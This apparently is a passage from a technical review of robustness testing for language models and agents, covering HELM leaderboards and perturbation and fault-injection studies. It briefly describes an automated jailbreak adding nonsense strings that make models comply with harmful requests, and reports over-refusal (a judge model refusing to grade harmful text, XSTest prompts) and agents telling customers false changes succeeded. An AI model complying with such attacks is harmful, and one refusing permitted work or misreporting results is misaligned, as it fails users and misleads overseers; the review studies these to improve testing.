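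This answers part of Burden's criticism. An ability estimate accounts for question difficulty, so it shouldn't change much when a tester swaps in easier questions. But the method infers difficulty from which models fail, and doesn't explain what makes a question hard or which skill a model lacks. On a fixed set of questions, it also ranks models the same way as a simple average. Stanford CRFM mainly presents it as a way to save money by choosing the most informative questions for each model.

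### Why HELM Lite dropped the measure

Cost was also the reason for the first major change to HELM. In December 2023, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller benchmark and renamed the original to HELM Classic. It described the original as conceptually elegant but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite tests only capabilities, using nine scenarios that include new ones on medicine, law and translation.

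HELM Lite left out robustness and fairness, and it doesn't alter test items. The stated reason was that both were "well correlated with accuracy" in the 2022 results, at least as HELM Classic had measured them. HELM Lite also left out calibration, because many newer models did not provide the probabilities of their answers, and it used one random choice of worked examples instead of three.

Leaving out altered items was a reasonable way to save queries, but as a judgement about robustness it relied on rather old evidence. HELM Lite covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which did not exist when HELM Classic measured the correlation. These newer models might have been less sensitive to typos than their predecessors, as text-davinci-002's small loss on film reviews suggests, or some of them might have had an unexpected weakness like that of TNLG v2. HELM Lite could not distinguish between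 these possibilities without altered items.

HELM Lite did keep a strict test of format, in which a model could lose credit for giving the right answer in the wrong form. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 partly because it followed the instructions less well. Liang and colleagues defended the strictness by pointing to agents, where a program has to read the model's output. Booking software may reject a chatty reply even if a person could find the date in it. The test is useful, but it measures whether a model follows one fixed instruction, not whether it keeps doing so when conditions change.

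### What the later leaderboards measure

None of the later text leaderboards below brought back HELM Classic's robustness score, as far as their published descriptions show.

| Leaderboard | Date | What it tests | Treatment of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | General capabilities | Dropped because of the correlation with accuracy |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Harmful or biased responses | Separate comparison using adversarial prompts |
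| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | Knowledge, reasoning, instructions and mathematics | No altered items in the account of its scenarios and prompts |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | Work with very long texts | No comparison of original and altered items |
| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | Arabic questions and safety | No comparison of original and altered items |

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the original idea. It combined five existing benchmarks and averaged the results. For one of them, HarmBench, it also compared ordinary harmful requests with versions altered by an automated attack, which adds a string of text that means nothing to a person but can cause a model to comply. Higher scores mean less harmful responses, and scores fell by an average of 25.9% on the altered requests.

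The nine models varied widely around the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879, a loss of about 10%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.633 to 0.281, a loss of 56%. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third on the ordinary requests and sixth on the altered ones, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, rose from sixth to third.

These figures also bear on the redundancy objection. The two sets of scores are strongly correlated (0.86), but a developer who used the ordinary scores to choose between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini would have picked the one that did worse under attack, by 0.602 to 0.765. A strong correlation can therefore hide a difference that would change a decision. The evidence covers only nine models from 2024 and concerns attacks, so it can't settle whether typos still affect models in proportion to their accuracy.

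HELM Safety uses models as judges, which adds some uncertainty because their failures can depend on the text they grade. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on one difficult set of responses, it successfully graded only about 73% of them, mainly because it refused to assess harmful text. They instead chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which both successfully graded nearly all of that set.

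HELM Safety also includes a benchmark called XSTest that resembles an equivariance test. One of its harmless prompts asks how to "kill a docker process", which means stopping a computer program. A model fails if it refuses because of the word "kill", or if it helps with a dangerous request phrased in innocent words. Like HELM's contrast sets, these prompts can show that a model responds to surface wording rather than meaning.

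HELM Capabilities moved further from HELM Classic's format. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), only two of its scenarios are multiple-choice tests, and the others require free-form text. Free-form scenarios may suit newer models, which people often use to write and solve problems. They also make the original robustness test harder to apply, for the same reason that its designers left summarization out of it in 2022.

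HELM Long Context surrounds the information a model needs with irrelevant material. In two of its five tasks, the model must answer a question from a few useful passages hidden among many others. A tester could turn this into a robustness test by asking the same question with and without the extra passages. The leaderboard uses one length setting, so its scores don't separate the effect of the extra text from the difficulty of the question.

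HELM Arabic averages the results of seven benchmarks. A bug in its first version changed the test conditions by leaving out the passage for some questions that depended on one, according to a later correction in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). Fixing the bug changed some scores slightly. The correction doesn't include the number of affected questions, so the change may be small only because there were few of them.

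Other researchers have used the HELM software for specialised benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's documentation, lists HEIM for text-to-image models, VHELM for models that handle both images and text, MedHELM for medical tasks, and a version for audio. It also lists *The Mighty ToRR*, a benchmark for "table reasoning and robustness" and the only one of the ten listed papers with robustness in its title. The list does not give each paper's metrics, so we cannot tell from it whether the image, medical and audio versions also measure robustness.

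Robustness has become less prominent in the software too. An older introduction by Stanford CRFM listed a collection of text changes, such as typos and dialect, for testing robustness and fairness. The current feature list includes efficiency, bias and toxicity instead. The programs that alter text are still documented, and users can still run them.

### Coverage of agents

None of the five later leaderboards in the table tests agents. They all give a model text and grade what it writes, even when the text is long or the answer is open-ended. Stanford CRFM lists tool use and realistic conversations with users among the things missing from HELM Long Context. None of the ten papers in the project's documentation mentions agents in its title.

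The official leaderboards are unlikely to fill this gap. Since HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, Stanford CRFM has ruled out adding new evaluations to them. Volunteers may still accept widely used scenarios into the software, which could in principle include one for agents. They also warn that existing tests may break as companies withdraw models or change the connections the software relies on, so repeating the old robustness tests may become harder.

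## Perturbation tests on single agents

HELM's leaderboards do not cover agents, but other researchers have applied its method to them by altering a task and comparing the scores. The main differences from HELM's tests are that testers can make changes in more places and usually grade the agent's actions rather than its written output.

### More places to disturb

A HELM item has one text to alter, whereas an agent that books the Lisbon trip reads new text at every step, including the user's request, the company's booking rules, notes from earlier conversations, descriptions of its tools and the results those tools return. A tester can alter any of these, at the start of the task or partway through. The effect of a change can also grow, because an agent's actions determine what it reads next. If a flight search returns the wrong date, the agent may search for hotels on that date and plan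 the rest of the trip around it.

Many agent tests measure success by the final state of the environment. In τ-bench, for example, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer, and a program then compares the resulting database with the one a correct solution would have produced. The agent can phrase its messages in any way. Checking the final state avoids much of the problem that kept summarization out of HELM's robustness tests, because a typo in a request doesn't change which flight should end up in the database.

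An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way. It might book the right flight but skip the identity check that the airline requires. Rabanser and colleagues cite such cases as one reason failure is hard to define for agents, and they score these violations separately.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

The test by Rabanser and colleagues is the most directly modelled on HELM. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files or code. GAIA grades a short final answer, so it is an exception to final-state scoring. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

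They ran each task five times without changes and then tested three kinds of perturbation:

- **Prompts.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Environment.** The software renamed fields and changed formats, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

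Most models scored close to the maximum on environment changes and faults. Their scores on reworded prompts varied much more, and the newest models were only modestly better. The group found it counterintuitive that agents could handle technical failures but not a change of wording.

The high scores on the fault test may reflect the software's ability to recover as much as the agent's. According to the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fault probability of 0.2 per call, the chance that a call produces a visible error is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would therefore see at least one error in about 19% of its runs, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

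The environment test may also have been easy. An agent that starts each run afresh reads the new field names in the tool descriptions and uses them. It has not come to rely on the old format, unlike the agent in the group's motivating example, which could break when a database's format changes overnight. The group acknowledged that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

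Rewording has the opposite problem, because it may change more than the tester intends. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which solves two of the steps for the agent. Other rewordings could lose a detail and make a task harder. The filter the group describes removes formatting errors and very short outputs but does not check meaning. However, all the models received the same rewordings, so flaws in the rewordings can't easily explain why some models were affected less than others.

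### A ratio of averages

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the same robustness score for all three kinds of change:

Robustness = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

This is retained performance with a cap at 1. Unlike HELM's worst-case score, it doesn't favour an agent merely for completing more tasks.

However, the ratio can miss damage that HELM's method would find. In the earlier example with five questions, typos made the model miss one question but helped it answer another. Its accuracy stayed at 0.8, so its ratio was 1, but its worst-case score over the two versions was 0.6. Similarly, an agent could fail different customers after every rewording and still get a ratio of 1.

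The cap can also make average ratios show a small loss where there is none. Suppose a change has no real effect and two models score ratios of 0.95 and 1.05 by chance. Their average is 1, but the cap lowers the second ratio to 1 and the average to 0.975.

### Missing, redundant and incorrect information

Larger losses appeared when researchers altered the information that agents needed for the task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to four targets: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context carried over from earlier work and the tool descriptions. For each target, the information could be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gave 12 combinations. In a coding task, for example, a tester might remove an error message that the agent needs for its diagnosis, add discussion of an unrelated project, or reverse an instruction to test code before merging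 it.

A language model chose and wrote the changes. A second model then checked that each change affected only one target, kept the goal the same and left the task solvable. When a change removed essential information, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

The group tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across several software applications and marks each task as pass or fail. Each model attempted every task once without changes and once with each of the 12 changes. The table shows seven of the models, with relative losses in brackets.

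| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
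| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks under perturbation. Clean scores predicted the losses poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and lost 46.6% of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clean score four points lower and lost 4.4%. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. A general index of model ability was only weakly related to the losses, and the relationship was not statistically significant on either benchmark. These results are evidence against the view that accuracy makes a separate robustness score redundant, at least for these agents and changes.

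The best model also depends on the measure. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of the ten models on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored eight points higher than Kimi-K3 on the perturbed tasks. A company that expects messy inputs and wants the most work done would choose DeepSeek-V4-Flash over Kimi-K3.

The most harmful kind of change differed between the benchmarks. Among the five models with detailed results for both, altered procedures and redundant information did the most harm on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination.

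### Why the losses were larger

Xu and colleagues found larger losses than Rabanser and colleagues, probably mainly because they made harsher changes. Renaming a field leaves all the necessary information in place, and rewording a request should too. If a number is removed, the agent has to notice the gap and then find the number or ask for it, whereas an invariance test in HELM's sense requires only that the agent keep doing the same thing.

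One APEX-Agents task shows the difference. It asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer, which requires three numbers:

(buyer's valuation multiple − acquisition multiple) × target's earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

The tester removed the number 17.1 from notes about the task. The number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could search, but the agent searched only for the earnings figure. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the acquisition price, not the added value. It would have earned credit for asking the user for the missing number.

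Visible errors may also be easier to handle than silent ones. In the tests of Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points. A missing tool produces an error when the agent tries to call it, but a false description may not. The comparison is tentative because each group had 19 cases, so the net loss was four successes with false descriptions and one with missing tools.

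The two studies also used different tasks and models, so harsher changes may not account for the whole gap. A better comparison would apply both sets of changes to the same agents and tasks.

Xu and colleagues also found that Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on a perturbed task than when it succeeded on a clean one. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs, some of them close to endless loops, caused most of the increase. Success rates don't measure this increase, but a company with a strict spending limit would have to count some of these successful runs as failures.

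### How far 25 tasks can go

The average losses are probably real, since all ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The results for individual models are much less certain, because each model attempted each clean task only once and one task is worth four points out of 100. Kimi-K3's one-point loss on APEX-Agents is smaller than the effect of a different result on a single task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point loss equals about ten tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck.

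Toolathlon's low clean scores make relative losses especially unstable. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1 on the perturbed tasks, but GLM-5.2 had the largest relative loss on the benchmark, 55.6%, compared with 40.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. One clean task accounts for the whole difference, because GLM-5.2 solved four (a score of 16) and Qwen3.8-Max solved three (a score of 12).

Testing each task 12 more times gives a better estimate of the results on that task, but it doesn't make the 25 tasks more representative. The Toolathlon sample was also not random, because it consisted of the tasks, out of 79, for which the group completed every run within its computing budget.

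Another reason for caution about DeepSeek-V4-Pro's small loss on APEX-Agents is that the same model selected the changes to each task, and the selection may have been biased towards changes it could handle. If so, the advantage did not carry over to Toolathlon, where it lost about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The group also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and keep using it. Only ten of the 30 runs came from APEX-Agents, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 41-point loss there. Over 300 runs, that loss equals the credit for 123 complete tasks. Partial credit might explain some of the difference, since an answer can lose points without failing.

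### Combining rewording, faults and repeated runs

Users may rephrase a request while a tool is failing, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a score, R(k, ε, λ), that covers both conditions and repeated runs. The score is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs when the request has been altered to degree ε and tools fail at a rate set by λ. Two versions of a request count as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger.

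The idea is more useful than the results, which cover only 20 tasks, each run twice, on two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12% as the rewording increased. Faults also noticeably hurt performance. The agents saw the error messages and had to recover by themselves, unlike in the test by Rabanser and colleagues. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reviewed its failures recovered from 35 of 52.

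Gupta describes 96.88% in one place as the success rate for single runs and in another as the rate of success in both of two runs. The figure matches 155 successes in 160 single runs, so the first description is probably right. The distinction matters because an agent that succeeds 96.88% of the time would succeed twice in a row only about 94% of the time, even if the task did not change.

### Inconsistency that looks like fragility

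This effect becomes much larger when testers apply HELM's worst-case method to agents. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of completing each task, however it is worded, and its runs are independent. A tester writes five versions of each request, runs each version once and gives credit only if all five runs succeed. The expected score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The 31-point drop comes entirely from variation between runs, although it looks like sensitivity to wording.

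The table shows the expected worst-case score for agents that are completely unaffected by wording.

| Success rate per run | Two versions | Five versions | Twelve versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The problem was smaller for HELM, whose core runs used two versions of each item and little or no randomness in the model's choice of words. Agents are harder to keep consistent. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but agents still often succeeded in one run of a task and failed in another. Small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change a word, and an agent's next action may depend on that word.

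A developer cannot identify the cause from the score alone. A second agent always behaves the same way when given the same text. It solves 90 of 100 tasks as written but fails 31 of those 90 in at least one of the other four versions. Its clean score is 0.90 and its worst-case score is 0.59, the same as the first agent's. The developer would need to make the first agent more consistent and the second better at handling different wording.

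To tell them apart, the tester can run the original request five times and again give credit only if all five runs succeed. The first agent scores 0.59 on this unperturbed control, and the second scores 0.90. More generally, if pₜⱼ is the chance of success on task t in version j, and version 0 is the original, the expected scores over T tasks and m versions are:

Worst case = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ₁ × pₜ₂ × … × pₜₘ

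Control = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ₀)ᵐ

The control minus the worst case measures the effect of the wording. It is zero for the first agent and 0.31 for the second.

The tester has to run this control because its score can't be calculated from the average success rate. An agent with an average of 0.9 may succeed nine times in ten on every task, or it may always solve 90% of the tasks and never solve the rest. The control score is 0.59 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

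Running each version several times also helps, but is not enough by itself. If the tester runs each of the five versions five times and keeps the lowest success rate, the first agent's expected score rises from 0.59 to about 0.74. With 20 runs of each version it rises to about 0.82, still below the agent's true success rate of 0.9, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. The control therefore needs the same number of runs, grouped the same way. For five versions with five runs each, the tester would run the original 25 times, divide the results into five groups of five and keep the lowest group's success rate. This takes 50 runs per task, instead of six to run the original and each of the five versions once.

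Comparing averages takes less computation and avoids this bias. The first agent averages 0.9 with or without rewording, so its ratio would be close to 1. The ratio used by Rabanser and colleagues has this advantage, although losses on some tasks can still cancel gains on others. Their design, with five runs of the original and one run of each of the five rewordings, could support both approaches. They could also compare how often an agent succeeds in all five runs of the original with how often it succeeds in all five rewordings.

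The average losses that Xu and colleagues report do not suffer from this bias either, because they compare mean scores. Chance could more easily affect which failures they selected to read. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time, with or without changes, would succeed on the clean run and fail on the perturbed one in 9% of pairs, or 27 of the 300 pairs on one benchmark. The runs in which a corrupted value reached the final answer are better evidence, because the reader can trace that value through the record.

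### When a fault test supports a stronger claim

Another difficulty arises in interpreting fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure and observing what follows. If a tool returns false information and the agent acts on it, a tester may conclude that the agent ignored evidence that the information was wrong, but the agent may not have seen any such evidence.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose that this stronger claim holds only if valid evidence against the false information was visible to the agent before it first used that information. The evidence must concern the same booking at the relevant time, come from a source at least as authoritative as the false statement, and be unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the statement, given what the agent already knows about the task and its tools.

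The tester has to check this condition in two stages. Before the test, they show that some permitted sequence of tool calls would reveal the evidence in time. After each run, they check whether the agent saw the evidence in time, because the agent chooses which tools to call and may miss it.

In one of their tests on τ-bench, the software blocked a change to a flight reservation but returned a message that the change had succeeded. The agent could discover the problem by looking up the reservation. Of 141 runs in the main analysis, 101 treated the change as real, usually by telling the customer that it had gone through. Those 101 runs divide as follows:

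| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the false message | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

False information spread in all 101 runs, but only 17 involved an agent relying on it despite having seen evidence against it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false message in all 30 of its runs but never looked up the reservation, so its runs don't test how it handles conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6-Luna looked up the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the message in one of them.

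Small details of the test can change these figures. He et al. compared matched runs with and without a cue to reread the reservation. With the cue, the agent saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs and accepted the false message in 76. Without it, the agent never saw the evidence in time and accepted the false message in all 115 runs.

Another test gives much stronger evidence than the blocked reservation change that agents can fail to use available information. The software moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight but left the outbound date unchanged in the same response, so agents could have noticed the conflict. They relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs.

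Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false message, 26 no longer stood by the message at the end, but 14 of the 17 that had seen the reservation beforehand still stood by the message. Even an agent that withdraws its claim may leave the customer on the wrong flight, so He and colleagues recommend reporting whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later changed its account, and whether it repaired the damage.

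Testers who want to run such checks at scale can't yet leave them entirely to other models. When He and colleagues described the fault to automated judges, the judges became fairly good at identifying runs in which the agent had relied on it. But even the best judge found the exact step where the reliance began in only 51% of cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had received false information but had not relied on it.

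The same condition limits what the failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash can show. In the acquisition example, the agent had not read the part of the slide deck that contained the missing multiple. That run shows that the agent failed to look for information, which a developer might fix by requiring it to check all the inputs before calculating. It doesn't show that the agent would have ignored the multiple after seeing it.

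## Fault-injection tests on multi-agent systems

In a multi-agent system, a mistake such as the planner's wrong return date in the Lisbon example can spread from one agent to the next. To study this, testers inject faults that mimic accidental errors into systems whose agents share a goal, and follow each fault through the system.

### How the tests work

The tester runs the system on a task without a fault, then repeats the run with the same task, models and settings and one fault added. A record of every message and tool call lets the tester compare the two runs step by step. There are four main places to put the fault:

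| Injection point | Example from the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| An agent's reasoning | The planner's plan gives the wrong return date |
| A message | The worker's message reaches the checker without the hotel price |
| A tool call | The flight search times out |
| Memory | The worker loses the part of the conversation that sets the 600-euro limit |

The final result does not show much of what happens after a fault is injected. Suppose the hotel price is missing from the worker's message. The system detects the fault if the checker notices the missing price, and contains it if no agent acts on the incomplete message. It recovers if the checker then gets the price and the trip still goes ahead correctly. The fault propagates if the checker approves the reservation anyway. The failure is silent if the trip costs 650 euros and no agent raised an alarm.

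As in single-agent tests, the tester needs repeated runs with and without the injected fault, and can blame an agent for missing the fault only if the agent had seen evidence that contradicted it.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present llmmas-otel in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. The tool records matched runs and can delay, drop or shorten messages. They tested a one-second delay on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. On average, the delay added about 1.3 seconds when applied to the planner's message in a simple system with a planner and a coder, and 59.2 seconds in ChatDev, a larger system that designs, writes and tests software.

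Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that small delays can cascade through a system. However, the median slowdown in ChatDev was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average slowdown. ChatDev's running time may also vary by a minute without any fault, since its models write different text in each run. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the slowdown is ordinary variation.

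AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the replies that agents receive from their models. Its 65 fault settings lowered success rates by up to about 50 points. Truncated and empty replies did more damage than the most severe faults because they passed through the systems silently, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a separate project, focuses on diagnosis. It provides 275 runs of five systems, including faulty and fault-free runs on the same inputs, with the fault labels removed.

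### One faulty agent in three structures

An influential early comparison of topologies came from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They compared three structures, with two existing systems for each:

- In a linear structure, messages go one way, from A to B to C.
- In a flat structure, the agents all exchange messages with one another.
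- A hierarchical structure combines one-way and two-way messages. In one of the systems, two agents debate and a judge decides.

The tests made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. By default, the second method altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

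Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. The exact figures are less certain because the paper's conclusion gives different losses for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. But the faulty agent had a different job in each system. It was the engineer who wrote the code in MetaGPT, a linear system modelled on a software company, and one of two debaters in the debate system. The comparison therefore measures both the effect of each system's structure and how much the system depended on the faulty agent.

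Faults did the most harm in code generation, where performance fell by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in mathematics and 4.7% in translation. One wrong line can break a program, whereas a wrong word may barely affect a translation score. Semantic errors also did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier for models to detect. In one case, a comment that a bug had been corrected led the agents to accept code that was still wrong.

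Some injected errors improved the results, which can happen when an obvious error prompts a second check. In one example, an agent noticed the injected error and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake.

The group also tested two remedies on a linear coding system. The Challenger is an added instruction that lets each agent question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. Rewriting the coder's instructions had lowered the system's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

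### Resilience as an area under a curve

Huang and colleagues mostly tested how one faulty agent affects a system. *ResMAS* instead measures what happens as every agent becomes less reliable. Each agent answers a question, then reads the answers of the agents linked to it and revises its own. After three rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer.

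If F(p) is the system's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is:

R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

This is the system's retained performance averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate it from six points on the curve:

R ≈ [½F(0) + F(0.2) + F(0.4) + F(0.6) + F(0.8) + ½F(1)] / [5F(0)]

Suppose a system's accuracy at the six error rates is 0.80, 0.76, 0.68, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.10. The sum in the first bracket is then 2.71, and dividing it by 4 gives a resilience of about 0.68.

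A single number makes systems easy to compare, but the formula gives an error rate of 0.9 as much weight as one of 0.1, even though few people would keep using a system whose agents answered at random nine times in ten. A system that guesses from the start would also get a perfect score of 1, because random errors can't make it worse. Reporting F(0) and the curve itself avoids both problems.

The researchers first plotted these curves for 30 randomly generated topologies on a task that requires valid chess moves. Accuracy fell as the error rate rose, but the multi-agent systems remained much more accurate than a single agent. Resilience generally increased with the number of agents and links.

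They then trained a model to design topologies and rewrote each agent's instructions to suit its position. These are some of the resulting resilience scores:

| Agents and links | Mathematics | General knowledge | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 10 links | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| 10 agents, 30 links | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| 20 agents, 20 links | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.790 |
| 20 agents, 60 links | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.823 |

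Doubling the number of agents and increasing the number of links sixfold raised resilience by between 0.025 and 0.073. This is a rather small gain for such a large increase in size, and some of the smaller increases slightly reduced resilience.

Voting corrects random errors most easily, because wrong answers rarely agree. If nine agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A vote won't help if all nine rely on the same wrong date from the planner, because they will probably all choose the wrong flight.

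### Faulty plans, roles and instructions

Faults that agents share are more common in the tests by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*. They defined 15 types of fault in seven categories:

| Category | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that cannot work; missing constraints or details |
| Memory | Lost conversation history; history cut down too far |
| Reasoning | False facts |
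| Action | The wrong tool; wrong values for a tool; wrongly formatted values |
| Configuration | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| User instructions | Contradictory requests; vague requests |
| Communication | Messages that return to their sender; repeated messages; messages to the wrong agents |

The group injected these faults by rewriting prompts, altering agents' outputs or redirecting messages. For faults that required a change of meaning, GPT-5-mini wrote the corrupted text. They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3:

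- MetaGPT passes coding tasks down a line of agents that share a pool of messages.
- Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction.
- Camel pairs a user agent with an assistant agent, here for online shopping.

Jia and colleagues define robustness as the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. The ranges below cover the two models:

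| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that cannot work | 43.8–55.9% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24.0–31.7% | 79.3–91.1% |
| Faulty user instructions | At most 13.7% | 16.7–40.5% |

Table-Critic probably did better because its judge could send mistakes back, whereas MetaGPT's agents work in sequence, so a bad plan affects everything after it. When information went missing, MetaGPT's later agents could often find it in a shared message pool, which helped MetaGPT keep over 90% of its successes, compared with about 67% for Camel. MetaGPT also kept over 93% when messages looped or multiplied, because ordinary software filters out duplicates before the agents read them.

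To test blind trust in another agent, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then put errors into the answers. The system kept only 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5, but 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. They attribute the difference to GPT-5 following the bad instruction more strictly. This is a weakness of the system, but it doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 a better judge in general, because a model that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones.

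The low scores for faulty user instructions are also hard to interpret. In one example, a request to sort data by revenue in descending order becomes a request to "organize the data appropriately". If the agents can't ask the user what this means, even a perfect system might choose a different order. Unlike most typos, this change removes information the agents need to complete the task correctly.

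The comparison between topologies is uncertain for two reasons. Each system did a different kind of task, so Table-Critic's advantage over MetaGPT may partly reflect the difference between reading tables and writing code. The group also ran each task only once per condition. Without injected faults, Camel solved fewer than 38% of its tasks, and some of those successes may have been lucky. If Camel had only a 60% chance of repeating each success, its robustness score would be about 60% even for a harmless fault.

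The group's most useful addition may be its account of what happens before the final result, which covers how often a system responds to a fault, how often the response fixes the fault, and how often the system then completes the task. A large gap between the last two rates would mean that repairs often come too late or leave other damage behind.

### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, made a better-controlled comparison of topologies by running the same tasks and models in each one. They studied communication faults, which can damage a system even if every agent works correctly.

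Their classification has 29 categories, drawn from 31 technical standards and earlier studies. Twenty are causes in the network, such as a broken cable or a lost connection. Two are broad groups of consequences, one for failures of execution or coordination and one for worse evidence and decisions. The other seven are symptoms that the receiving agent can encounter:

- The message arrives late.
- It never arrives.
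- Its meaning has changed.
- It is unreadable or incomplete.
- It arrives more than once.
- It is out of order or out of date.
- It breaks the expected format.

Causes and symptoms don't match one to one. In 3,600 runs with network faults, 36.0% showed none of the tracked symptoms. A fixed delay made messages late in 58.3% of runs and caused a timeout in the other 41.7%. A tester who wants to know how agents handle missing messages should therefore remove the messages directly, because a network fault may have some other effect.

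In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues did this with 100 tasks involving shopping sites, site administration, an online forum, software repairs and office work. They used three models and three topologies:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent.
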